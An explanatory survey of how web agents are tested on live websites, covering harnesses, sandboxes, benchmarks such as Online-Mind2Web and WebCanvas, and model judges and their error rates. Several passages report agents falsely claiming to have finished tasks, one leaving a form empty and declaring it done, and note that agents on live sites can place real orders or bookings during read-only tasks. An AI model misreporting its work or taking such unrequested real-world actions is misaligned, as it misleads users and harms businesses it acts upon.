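# Evaluating Web Agents on the Live Web: Comparison Methods, Changing Websites and the Risks of Real Actions

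## What is a web agent, and what does testing one on the live web involve?

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. A user gives it a task in ordinary words, such as finding the cheapest bus between two cities next Saturday, and the agent works through web pages step by step until it has found an answer or completed the task. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, it can also click, type and scroll, and on many sites it can log in, post, book and pay. Live-web evaluation means testing the agent on real public websites as they are at that moment, instead of on copies built for testing.

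Companies now offer these agents to the general public. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots both launched in September 2026, and their makers promote them for booking trips, ordering food and shopping. So far, businesses receive few orders from agents. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that AI agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries on Uber in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries. Office work and personal administration seem to be more common uses. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), ordinary users began letting agents control their browsers, manage their calendars and edit their files at the beginning of 2026. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown, now a year old, based on requests from 100,000 people using the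 agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and handling email made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the task is to find the cheapest bus from Leeds to Glasgow next Saturday, starting from the home page of a ticket site. Software around the model loads the page and converts it into a form the model can read. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) offers three options: a screenshot, the page's raw HTML, or its accessibility tree, a shorter outline that gives each element's role, text and properties. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024) draws a numbered box around almost everything clickable in the screenshot, so the model can refer to box 7 instead of a pixel position.

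The model reads the task and this first observation, then writes a short thought and one action, such as typing "Leeds" into box 4. WebVoyager allows seven actions: click, type into a text box, scroll, wait, go back, jump to a search engine, and answer. The software carries out the action, the site responds with a list of stations in Leeds, and the model receives a new observation that includes the list. It picks a station, then does the same for Glasgow. The date takes longer, because the model has to work out which day "next Saturday" is and find it in a pop-up calendar, perhaps after closing a cookie notice that covers the page. On the results page, the fares may be listed by departure time, so the model sorts them by price or scrolls through the whole list. Once it has found the lowest fare, it issues the answer action, and the run ends.

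He and colleagues write this loop in symbols. Let I be the user's instruction, oₜ the observation at step t and aₜ the action at step t. Then

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I),  aₜ = M(cₜ),  oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ).

The context cₜ holds the full history of the run so far. The model M uses it to choose the next action, and the environment E (the browser and the website behind it) returns the next observation. The full history soon grows too long, so WebVoyager gives the model only the three latest observations and all earlier thoughts and actions. A fare that the model saw eight steps ago therefore stays in the context only if the model wrote it down in a thought. WebVoyager also stops every run after 15 steps.

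The record of one run is its trajectory: the pages or screenshots that the model received, the actions it took and its final answer. One trajectory printed by He and colleagues is a row of screenshots from Apple's website, in which the agent looks up where a customer near a given postcode can collect an iPad cover soonest. It ends with the name of a shop. Somebody who did not watch the bus search can use its trajectory to check whether the agent chose Saturday.

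### The model and its harness

The model in this loop produces only text. Software called the harness does the rest by showing the model pages, offering it actions and carrying them out. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites, and splits each of the agent's steps into four stages that all depend on the harness. The harness has to turn the model's reply into the intended action (parsing), carry out that action on the page (execution), report how the page responded (feedback) and show the model what it needs to see next (observation).

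Han's agent had trouble at each of these stages. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot before the model saw it, and the harness did not correct for this, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. On the bus site, a click meant for the search button would have landed above it and to the left. Some drop-down menus did not appear in the screenshots because the browser draws them outside the page. In one task the model clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Both faults look like bad reasoning by the model to someone who reads only the final answer.

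Harnesses also differ in what they show the model and what they let it do. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that a single observation with the full accessibility tree, the HTML and a screenshot routinely exceeds 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), so designers have to decide what to leave out. The harness in *Back to Basics* (2026) doesn't let the model search the web or run code inside the page, and it allows 40 actions per task on sandbox sites and 100 on the live web. *LoWAgent* (2026) combines filling in and submitting a form into one action, so there is no step at which the form is complete but unsent.

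A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. Han used the same model in all four of his contest entries, and the official score rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 as he repaired the harness, though part of the rise may be ordinary variation between runs on live sites. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness, and treats performance as a property of the pair. The public leaderboard of *WebPageBench* (2026) lists 24 such pairs.

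To compare models, a tester has to run them in the same harness. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared five models in the open-source harness Browser Use. But one of the five could not process images and worked from the text alone, so the models did not all receive the same observations.

Researchers also use the word "harness" for part of the test. The "evaluation harness" of *SentinelBench* (2026) is the program that starts the agent, runs the test and computes the scores. It is separate from the harness around the model, which is part of the agent.

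### Snapshots, sandboxes and live sites

A tester can run an agent on three kinds of website. A snapshot is a copy of real pages saved as files. A sandbox is a working website, with copied or invented content, that the tester controls and can reset after each run. A live site is the public website itself, with its real owner and customers. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing benchmarks into these three categories, while *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) groups snapshots and sandboxes together as offline environments.

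The early benchmarks and the models tested on them are now outdated, but later work takes most of its tasks and vocabulary from them. World of Bits, a 2017 benchmark, used small, simplified pages. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) followed with a sandboxed online shop that had 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests. Each run ended with a simulated purchase. The same group also tried its trained agents on the real amazon.com and ebay.com, so WebShop is also an early case of live testing.

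Two benchmarks followed in the summer of 2023. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and saved the pages as snapshots. The agent receives a saved page and has to predict which element the person used next and whether they clicked it, typed into it or selected an option. WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, is a sandbox with a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store, each filled with data from real counterparts. It has 812 tasks, and a script resets all the sites to the same initial state.

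Benchmarks on live sites first appeared in 2024. WebVoyager (He and colleagues, 2024) is both an agent and a set of 643 tasks on 15 popular sites such as Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. It leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) moved 542 Mind2Web tasks to the current versions of the websites and called the result Mind2Web-Live. For each task they marked "key nodes", the steps that every route to the goal must pass through. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 questions that take a person at least several minutes of browsing to answer and whose answers are unlikely to change soon. Online-Mind2Web (Xue and colleagues, 2025) has 300 tasks on 136 sites.

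Researchers still use several of these task sets. *Back to Basics*, from October 2026, uses WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and a reduced version of WebArena. WebRetriever, the benchmark used in the contest Han entered, is larger, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites.

That contest is a good example of a live test. Each team submitted its agent's code, and the organisers ran it on 100 tasks that the teams had not seen. The agent started from a given address in an ordinary Chrome browser and had limited time. It had to find the answer by operating the site's own pages, without a search engine, stored answers or direct queries to the site's data, and it could not retry a failed task. Afterwards the organisers checked the answers and reviewed the trajectories and code by hand.

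Testers on the live web control the agent but not the websites it visits. Zhou and colleagues could define WebArena's environment as deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next page. On a live site, which someone else runs, the same search may return different fares or a different layout tomorrow. A program that checks a WebArena run can also look in the shop's database to see whether an order exists, while the tester of a live run normally has only the trajectory, the answer and whatever the site shows to any visitor.

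### Tasks that only read and tasks that change something

Finding the cheapest bus is a read-only task because it leaves the bus company with the same seats for sale. Buying the ticket requires a state-changing action, one that alters something outside the browser, such as posting, booking, paying or sending a contact form. In WebArena, Zhou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between tasks that involve finding information or navigating to a page and tasks that involve creating or changing content or settings. One of their examples of the second kind is deleting a scammer's reviews.

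Most everyday uses of the web can involve either finding information or taking action. Yang and colleagues' task list for Comet includes, under flights, searching and filtering, summarising, adding to the cart, and booking. The wording of a task does not always make clear where the agent should stop. Akkil and colleagues point to a WebVoyager task about hotels near the Louvre that begins "Book a highly-rated hotel with a swimming pool", although the agent was only meant to find one. An agent that took the wording literally would try to reserve a room, and perhaps to pay for it. Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark replaces "book" with "find".

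The effect of a state-changing action depends on where the test takes place. With a snapshot it has no effect, because the agent only predicts the next step. In a sandbox it changes the tester's own copy of the site, and the reset undoes it. On a live site a real company receives the order, or real people read the post. An agent may take such an action even during a "read-only" task, since the label only describes the task as the tester wrote it. The bus site probably has a buy button next to every fare, and an agent with a read-only task can still press it.

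### Scoring a run alone or against another run

Absolute scoring, one of two ways to score a run, judges each run by itself against a standard fixed for the task. Often the standard is all or nothing, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it completed. WebShop also gives partial credit. One of its requests asks for sneakers that meet four conditions: they must be waterproof, have soft soles, come in black and blue, and cost less than 90 dollars. A pair that meets all of them except the colour earns three quarters of a point. The formula multiplies this fraction by a factor for the type of product, which lowers the score if the agent bought something other than sneakers.

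Head-to-head comparison means judging which of two runs of the same task was better. In BrowserArena, a user enters a task, and two randomly chosen models carry it out in the same harness. The user then sees both answers, with an animation of every step, and votes for one or for a tie. Each contest is called a battle, and the votes from many battles produce a ranking. Nobody has to write a correct answer beforehand, so users can submit vague or open-ended tasks. However, a vote does not establish that either agent finished the task. Anupam and colleagues deliberately left out a "both are bad" option because they wanted to measure partial progress, so an agent that fails the task can still win if the other got stuck sooner.

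## What does the live web show that a sandbox hides?

Live sites are closer to what an agent meets when it works for a real user, while a sandbox gives the tester more control.

### The case for live sites

No sandbox comes close to the variety of the live web. WebArena has four main websites, while Online-Mind2Web covers 136. Xue and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of fully replicating a modern website. They also point out that a site's design can make the same goal much harder to reach than it is on another site. For example, one bus company may list its dates in a plain menu, while another uses a calendar that opens over the page.

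*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that sandboxes overstate how robust agents are because they lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays of real sites. *WebCoach* (2025) adds login gates and shifting page layouts to the list. According to *WebHarbor* (2026), replicas that look like the original site may still lack correct search, booking or payment logic. Some questions, such as what the cheapest fare is for next Saturday, can only be answered correctly on the live web, because a sandbox has only invented or old fares.

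Live benchmarks leave out many of the difficulties of the live web. Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager drop sites with strong bot protection, and AssistantBench avoids questions whose answers change. *WebHarbor* notes that live benchmarks rarely include tasks behind a login, although many everyday requests need one. A sandbox may be more realistic for those tasks, because the tester can give every agent an account that already has a history.

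### The case for a sandbox

Suppose two agents must buy the same pair of shoes. In a sandbox, both start with the same stock, the same prices and an empty basket, and the tester knows which order the shop's database should hold at the end. If one agent fails, the tester can rule out a change in price or stock as the cause. On a live site, the second agent may find the shoes sold out, or the site may block it because of the country it connects from.

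Some tasks are almost impossible to score outside a sandbox. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tests tedious work such as collecting large amounts of information from web pages. It runs on WebArena's sandboxed sites because product listings and review counts on real sites change too often for a fixed answer to stay correct.

Control also helps a tester find out why an agent failed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tracks the state of ten kinds of site, including mail, shopping and calendar sites, and separates exploration (roughly, finding what the task needs) from execution. On the shopping site, Claude's computer-use agent succeeded at exploration in 98.9% of runs but completed the task in only 82.8%, so it mostly went wrong after finding what it needed. On the calendar site both figures were 79.4%, which points to exploration as the problem. *StressWeb* (2026) adds planned disturbances, like those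 on the real web, to sites the tester controls, so a drop in the score has a known cause.

Agents can attempt purchases, cancellations and deletions from start to finish in a sandbox because nothing they do there affects other people. On live sites, testers can repeat runs to compensate for changing prices, but each repeated purchase places another order with a real shop.

A score can still be wrong when the end state is known. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that the rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to underreport success. Xue and colleagues reprint figures showing that human reviewers passed 55.1% of a set of WebArena runs by an agent using Claude 3.7, while the rule-based checks passed 30.8%.

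### Six agents on 136 live sites

By early 2025, the developers of agents such as OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark made agents look more capable than they were, and built Online-Mind2Web to test this. They kept 167 tasks from the original Mind2Web, rewrote 24 more, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They sorted the 300 tasks by the number of steps a person needed, with 83 easy tasks taking up to five steps, 143 medium tasks six to ten, and 74 hard tasks eleven or more.

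Six agents attempted all the tasks. Each run began on a given website, and agents were instructed not to use Google Search because the study was meant to measure navigation. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents were close together, with SeeAct at 30.7%, Browser Use at 30.0%, Claude Computer Use 3.5 at 29.0% and Agent-E at 28.0%. SeeAct was a simple agent from early 2024, so three later systems had failed to improve on it. Average success fell sharply as tasks got longer, by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard.

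WebVoyager also runs on live sites, so a move to the live web does not explain the fall from 90% to 30% or 60%. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, range of websites and methods of judging success. WebVoyager's model judge often marked tasks as successful when agents had wrongly reported finishing them.

Not all of the errors are specific to the live web. Wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures, and navigation errors another 19.6%. A sandboxed shop has filters too, and would probably have exposed the same weakness in filtering. However, Xue and colleagues name pop-ups, along with repeated actions, as a main reason why failed runs took more steps than successful ones.

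### An agent that only searched

To find out how easy WebVoyager was, Xue and colleagues built a deliberately crude agent. It wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was on that page, without doing anything else on the site. It succeeded on 51 of 100 tasks sampled from across WebVoyager's 15 sites.

The same agent solved 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, including nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium and 3% of the hard. With samples of this size, chance could shift either total by up to about ten percentage points, far too little to explain the difference.

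A live benchmark can be too easy because an agent can search Google instead of navigating the site. A task that seems to require ten clicks through a recipe site may need only one good query. A sandbox largely avoids this problem because an invented shop is in no search index, so the agent has to use the shop itself. Testers on the live web have to forbid the shortcut. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, the benchmark team's own page, still instructs developers to start each task on the specified site and not on Google.

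The difference between the two live benchmarks persists with newer models. *HyWe* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.1% on WebVoyager and 74.7% on Online-Mind2Web. The older GPT-5, working from screenshots with numbered boxes, scores higher on WebVoyager (90.6%) but much lower on Online-Mind2Web (57.7%).

### Scores in 2026

The results of 2025 are now history. The best agents complete nearly all of Online-Mind2Web, although the scores come from different judges.

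| Agent | Score | Who judged the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | Human reviewers for the official leaderboard |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | Human reviewers for the official leaderboard |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own model judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, by an unpublished method |

The top two scores appear in *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* by Careerflow, a data company that took over the benchmark's human evaluation. Kohli (2026) describes the procedure in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. More than one trained reviewer judges each trajectory independently, and a quality check and a final review follow. Developers submit their agents' trajectories and pay $3,500 for the full set of 300, and part of the fee goes to the university group behind the benchmark. Careerflow's evaluation is stronger evidence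 than a company's judgment of its own agent, though the company being judged still pays for it.

In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Browser Use's chief executive, Müller, describes the company's result. The company counted all 300 tasks, including ones that others drop as impossible, and published its results and judgments. Its agent can run Python code to extract data from a page, as well as click and type. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports the 92.8% for an agent working from screenshots alone. Müller objects that OpenAI did not publish its judge, its harness or the results for individual tasks.

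The choice of judge can change which model ranks higher. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that tracks published scores, reports that human reviewers put Claude 4.0 ahead of Claude 4.5, by 61.0% to 55.0%. WebJudge, the benchmark's own model judge, put Claude 4.5 ahead by 59.3% to 47.7%. Trackers also sometimes list different scores for the same agent. Steel.dev lists an agent called TinyFish at 90%, while Müller's table lists it at 81%.

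The top agents now score almost the same on the benchmark. Hark and Yutori differ by about one task in 300. Müller attributes Browser Use's few failures to unavailable or changed sites and unclear prompts, and calls for harder benchmarks. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* warns against comparing scores obtained with different environments, step limits and evaluation methods.

These scores also don't mean that agents can do nearly everything on the live web. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported a top score of 33% on ClawBench, a test of everyday online tasks on real websites (*33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形*, 2026). Steel.dev lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the ClawBench leader. That model is well behind today's best, so the 33% figure may understate what agents can now do.

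### The same agents in both settings

A sandbox can be a harder test for an agent than a benchmark on live sites. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the WebArena sandbox, and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. These scores don't show that live sites themselves are easier, because the tasks were different, the scoring probably differed too, and in the sandbox the model received the page's code as well as screenshots.

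*WebNavigator* (2026) compares a new agent with earlier ones both in a sandbox and on the live web, which helps developers see whether progress in the sandbox carries over. The new agent beat the earlier ones on WebArena, the sandbox, and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, so in this case the improvement was not confined to the sandbox. On Online-Mind2Web, it scored 41.3% with GPT-4o, compared with 27.0% for Agent-E with the same model.

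An evaluation can also fall between a sandbox and the live web by using real software with test content. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), agents edited files in a real OneDrive folder using the real web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and they saw only screenshots. A program then checked the saved files item by item. The three best models scored 98% on 52 tasks. Most lost points came from misreading the screen. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

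That design combines a real commercial website with a known end state, and it doesn't touch other people's data. It works because the tester owns the files, so it can't be used with a bus company's fares or another person's reviews.

### Matched conditions, not identical runs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that much of the disagreement comes from using one score to answer several questions. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The scores compare the models if both ran in the same harness under the same conditions. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the better model. Zhu and colleagues liken this to motor racing, where a lap time measures the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, so a faster lap does not prove that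 the engine is better.

A tester has to make two decisions before the test. The first, the "candidate boundary", is whether to compare models inside a fixed harness or complete agents. The second, the "condition policy", is whether to keep everything outside that boundary fixed or vary it in a planned way to see whether the result holds up. Any other difference between the runs is a confound, meaning that it, rather than the candidate, could explain the result.

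On Princeton's leaderboard, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 swap places when the harness changes. The pages *Online Mind2Web* and *Browser Use* cover models from 2025 in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. GPT-5 scores 42.3% in SeeAct and 32.0% in Browser Use, while Claude Sonnet 4 scores 36.7% and 40.0%. Each figure comes from a single run through the benchmark, so chance may account for part of the reversal.

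Zhu and colleagues then address the objection that sandboxes sacrifice realism. They reply that a comparison of models needs matched conditions, "not identical trajectories". Two agents that choose different actions will see different pages even if the environment E from the agent loop is the same for both. The comparison is still sound, because only E has to match. A sandbox matches E by resetting it. On the live web, E changes by the hour, so the closest substitute is what Zhu and colleagues call paired repeated live runs. In the bus example, both agents would search for the same journey at about the same time and from the same country, and the tester would repeat the pair until temporary differences averaged out.

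Zhu and colleagues conclude that sandbox and live results complement each other rather than replace each other. Complete agents can be compared while the live web changes if they all get the same kinds of task and the same access rules, judge and budget. The 2026 Online-Mind2Web scores describe complete agents, so by this standard, scores from different judges do not belong in one ranking.

The argument justifies live testing for claims about complete agents under stated conditions. It is less help in deciding how close a match must be, which Zhu and colleagues concede depends on the domain. Bot defences are a hard case. Müller writes that Browser Use added "the stealthiest browser infrastructure" to its agent. If a site lets that agent in and blocks a rival at the same moment, a comparison of complete agents can fairly count the difference, since the browser is part of the product, but in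 a comparison of models the block is a confound. A tester who records only success or failure can't tell which of the two results reflects the model's performance.

Testing agents under the same conditions does not fix a bad task. Two agents could attempt WebVoyager at the same minute in the same harness, and about half the tasks would still be solvable with one search. Zhu and colleagues explicitly leave task validity out of their argument. They also cannot say whether a sandbox ranking predicts the ranking on live sites. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks on a real site and on a faithful copy. The results for GPT-5.4 and WebNavigator do not provide this test because the tasks changed along with the setting.

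The scheme does not cover harm to other people, and Zhu and colleagues leave its extension to safety-focused tests for further study. If two agents each book a room on a live hotel site under perfectly matched conditions, the comparison is fair, but the hotel is left with two bookings for guests who will never arrive.

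## How is success judged when the right answer keeps changing?

A fair comparison also needs a way to decide whether each run succeeded. On the live web the tester often can't write down the correct answer in advance, because Monday's cheapest bus may not be the cheapest on Tuesday.

### Reference answers that expire

The simplest method is to write a reference answer once and compare every run with it. This takes little work, but the answer must still be correct on the day of the run. When He and colleagues wrote answers for WebVoyager's 643 tasks, they labelled each one "golden" or "possible". A golden answer lists every acceptable response and should stay correct for at least a short time. Only 22.3% of the tasks, about 143, had golden answers. The others were open-ended (a summary, for instance), had too many acceptable responses to list, or asked for live information such as a flight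 price. A script that compared answers with the reference would mark an agent wrong for reporting today's price if the price had changed. He and colleagues therefore relied mainly on people, who reviewed the agent's whole trajectory.

Testers can keep reference answers if they ask only for facts that don't change, as AssistantBench did in 2024. *LIVEWEB-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 342 queries for extracting data from 15 live sites, all limited to stable facts such as those on a page about the 2022 World Cup final. The layout of such a page may change between runs without making the reference answer wrong.

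This rules out many everyday requests, such as checking fares, stock levels or hotel room availability. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) criticises fixed-answer benchmarks for moving away from what users really ask. The method also can't score a task that has no answer to report, such as putting an item in a basket.

### Checking the steps instead of the answer

WebCanvas, by Pan and colleagues, checks whether the agent completed each task's required steps, called key nodes. One task asks for top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Its key nodes are reaching the page of upcoming films, filtering by adventure and sorting by popularity. The agent can reach the page from the home page or a search engine, and it can sort before or after filtering. None of the checks depends on which film is at the top of the list, so a new release doesn't invalidate the task.

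Each check is based on the page address, the element the agent used, or the value in that element. When the task is to search Yelp for parking with free wi-fi, the address must contain "WiFi.free". Other checks require an exact match or ask a language model whether the meaning fits. On the games shop Steam, the address doesn't show whether the agent has put a game's extra content in the basket, so the check tests whether the agent used a specific button. Pan and colleagues used addresses wherever they could, because a redesign is more likely to move a button than to change an address.

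The agent gets a point for each key node and completes the task if it reaches all of them. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4, reached 48.8% of the nodes but completed only 23.1% of the tasks. Key nodes can also show when an agent stops too early. One agent, asked to track a rebate at the hardware chain Menards, opened the tracking form, left it empty and declared the task finished.

A correct run can still fail if the site changes or the agent takes a route that the annotators overlooked. If Yelp renamed its wi-fi filter, every later run of that task would lose the point. Within three months, Pan and colleagues had to delete seven tasks and re-annotate eleven. The checks also can't adapt to circumstances, which they would need to do for a task like booking a flight to Hawaii if the weather looks good. Pan and colleagues left out all tasks with specific dates or times, so the search for a bus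 next Saturday would not have qualified.

An agent can also pass the checks without doing what the user wanted. Reaching the last key node guaranteed that the task was complete in only 46 of the 104 test tasks, so Pan and colleagues also score the earlier nodes. None of the checks cover the agent's answer, so an agent could filter and sort the films correctly, then report the wrong one and still pass.

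### WebJudge, step by step

A model judge can read the run as a person would, without a stored answer or a list of addresses. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, receives the task T, the list of actions A and the screenshots I, and returns one of two outcomes:

O = Evaluator(T, A, I), where O is "success" or "failure".

The method works in three steps. One benchmark task, for example, asks for used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB, sorted by highest price.

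1. **Extract the key points.** The model sees only the task and lists its explicit requirements. Here these would be used Mercedes-Benz cars, the range of years and the sorting. It may not add requirements of its own. Words such as "cheapest" or "latest" become a requirement to use the site's sort function.
2. **Select the screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more. A picture of the year filter should pass, while a picture of a cookie notice should not.
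3. **Decide the outcome.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions. It writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict.

OpenAI's Operator attempted this task and set the filter to 2001–2012. That is a failure because WebJudge's instructions require filters to match the requested range exactly, and they list this pair of ranges as an example.

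The second step exists because trajectories can be very long. Operator's often have more than 100 screenshots. Giving the judge all of them can exceed its context window, but the last screenshot alone may not show a filter the agent set much earlier.

WebJudge can handle changing answers because it mostly checks whether the agent searched correctly. If the agent applies the right filters and the site returns no results, for example because a bus is sold out, the run still counts as a success. But an agent that reaches the goal another way can fail. Typing all the requirements into a search box counts as a failure, even if the results happen to fit. An agent that finds the lowest fare by reading through the list passes only if the page already shows every available bus.

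Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts with human ones on runs by the six agents in their study. WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini. A version with a small model trained to select the screenshots reached 87.0%. The WebVoyager paper had reported 85.3% agreement for its own judge, but on these runs the figure was only 73.9% or 78.7%, depending on the model. This was mainly because the judge accepted agents' false reports. All these figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, and a judge that uses a current model may well do better.

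### A 15% error and a 5-point gap

If a judge gets 15% of runs wrong on a 300-task benchmark, it gives 45 wrong verdicts for each agent. A 5-point gap between two agents is only 15 tasks, so whether the gap is real depends on which runs the judge gets wrong.

Let p be an agent's true success rate, α the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and β the share of successful runs that it fails. The judge then reports a success rate of

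q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

If α and β are the same for both agents, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − α − β). With both at 15%, a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, and the better agent normally stays ahead. But a judge can be stricter with one agent than with another, as it was with the two best agents that Xue and colleagues tested:

| Who judged | Operator | Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Gap in points |
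|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 61.3% | 56.3% | 5.0 |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 71.8% | 59.7% | 12.1 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 58.3% | 47.3% | 11.0 |
| WebJudge with the small trained model | 59.0% | 48.7% | 10.3 |

All three versions more than doubled Operator's 5-point lead over Claude. The published success and agreement rates imply that o4-mini wrongly failed about 40 of Claude's 169 successful runs (24%) but only about 29 of Operator's 184 (16%). It also wrongly passed about 20 of Operator's failed runs and 13 of Claude's. If it had been stricter with Operator instead, the lead could have disappeared or reversed.

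Running the judge again doesn't correct its errors. Over three repeats with GPT-4o, the success rates varied by only about one point, so the judge was mostly making the same kinds of error each time. Changing the model may replace one kind of error with another. On runs from AgentRewardBench, 82.0% of those that WebJudge passed with o4-mini were real successes, but it passed only 47.8% of all the successful runs. With GPT-4o, only 73.7% of the runs it passed were real successes, but it passed 71.2% of all the successful runs.

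Many published gaps are smaller than 5 points. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind Princeton's leaderboard, the top six entries on Online-Mind2Web range from 38.3% to 42.3%, a spread of 12 tasks. A judge that makes 45 errors per entry can't rank them reliably. The problem is worse for today's best agents. If an agent completes 97% of the tasks, a judge with α and β at 15% would report about 83%. Only a much more accurate judge or careful human review can settle differences of one or two tasks at the top.

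### Fixed criteria and an open answer

Testers can also write down the requirements for a good answer and accept any answer that meets them. *Mind2Web 2* does this for 130 long search tasks. For a shopping task, it checks whether the products an agent finds meet the task's requirements, so its designers didn't need to know in advance which products those would be. Each task has a tree of yes-or-no checks, with 50 nodes on average and up to 603. Some nodes are critical. A parent node scores 0 if any critical node beneath it scores below 1. Otherwise its score is the average of the non-critical nodes beneath it, or 1 if there are none.

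In one example, the agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so a list that exceeds it scores 0. A list within the budget with four correct pieces out of five scores 0.8. One model-based tool extracts names, prices and links from the agent's answer, and another opens the cited pages to check whether they support the answer.

A human evaluator repeated 720 of these checks and disagreed with the judge on 35. A developer of the judges then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge had made 7 errors, which gives an accuracy of 99.03%. Four of these errors came from text hidden in collapsed sections of a page. Nobody reviewed the checks on which the evaluator and the judge agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

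The 99% can't be compared with WebJudge's 85% because it applies to single checks, not whole runs. An average task has 34 yes-or-no checks at the ends of its tree. If errors were independent, about 28% of such tasks would have at least one wrong check, though not every wrong check changes the result. The best system in 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, fully completed 28% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 0.54.

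Partial scores matter more as tasks get longer. *Odysseys* (2026) tests agents on the live web with 200 tasks taken from real browsing sessions, such as planning a trip across several services. It found a single pass or fail inadequate for tasks this long, so it grades each one on an average of 6.1 criteria. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that gets one hotel date wrong in an otherwise good travel plan scores the same as one that never started.

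### EverydayBench and the studio rental

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) extends this approach to finished work such as recommendations, plans, tables and files. It has 77 tasks, with an average of 7.6 success criteria each. At least three people agreed on the criteria before any agent ran.

In one task, the agent searches public listings for a studio to rent and recommends one to three properties. Any property is acceptable if it meets the criteria, so a flat that somebody rents the next morning doesn't make the task obsolete. Suppose an agent recommends a studio at $1,450 a month plus $60 for parking, and the user's limit is $1,600. EverydayBench checks the recommendation in three ways:

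- **Direct tests** are ordinary code. They recalculate the monthly total, $1,510, and the cash needed to move in, and compare both with the limits.
- **Source checks** open the listing that the agent cited, as it is at the time of judging, and look for the rent and the availability date. If the page now shows $1,495, it doesn't support the agent's figure. If the page won't load, the claim counts as unverified, not as false.
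- **Rubrics** cover what needs judgment, such as whether the recommendation explains the trade-offs between the properties. For each part of the work, a written description says what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5.

A model judge (GPT-5.4) reads the submitted work and the results of the checks, then scores each part from 1 to 5. The overall score is the weighted average as a percentage of 5. To pass, a task needs at least 85% overall and no part below 3. For example, a task with four equally weighted parts scored 5, 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.25, or 85%, but fails because one part is below 3.

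A failed source check doesn't automatically fail the task. The judge takes it into account when scoring, so a "strict pass" can still contain an unsupported claim. The source checker also makes mistakes, which is one reason to be cautious with its results. Huang and colleagues planted 472 errors, such as a changed price or a link to the wrong page, and the checker caught 90.7% of them. It also flagged 11.7% of the claims they had left unchanged. At those rates, if 10 claims in 100 were wrong, it would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 10 or 11 correct ones.

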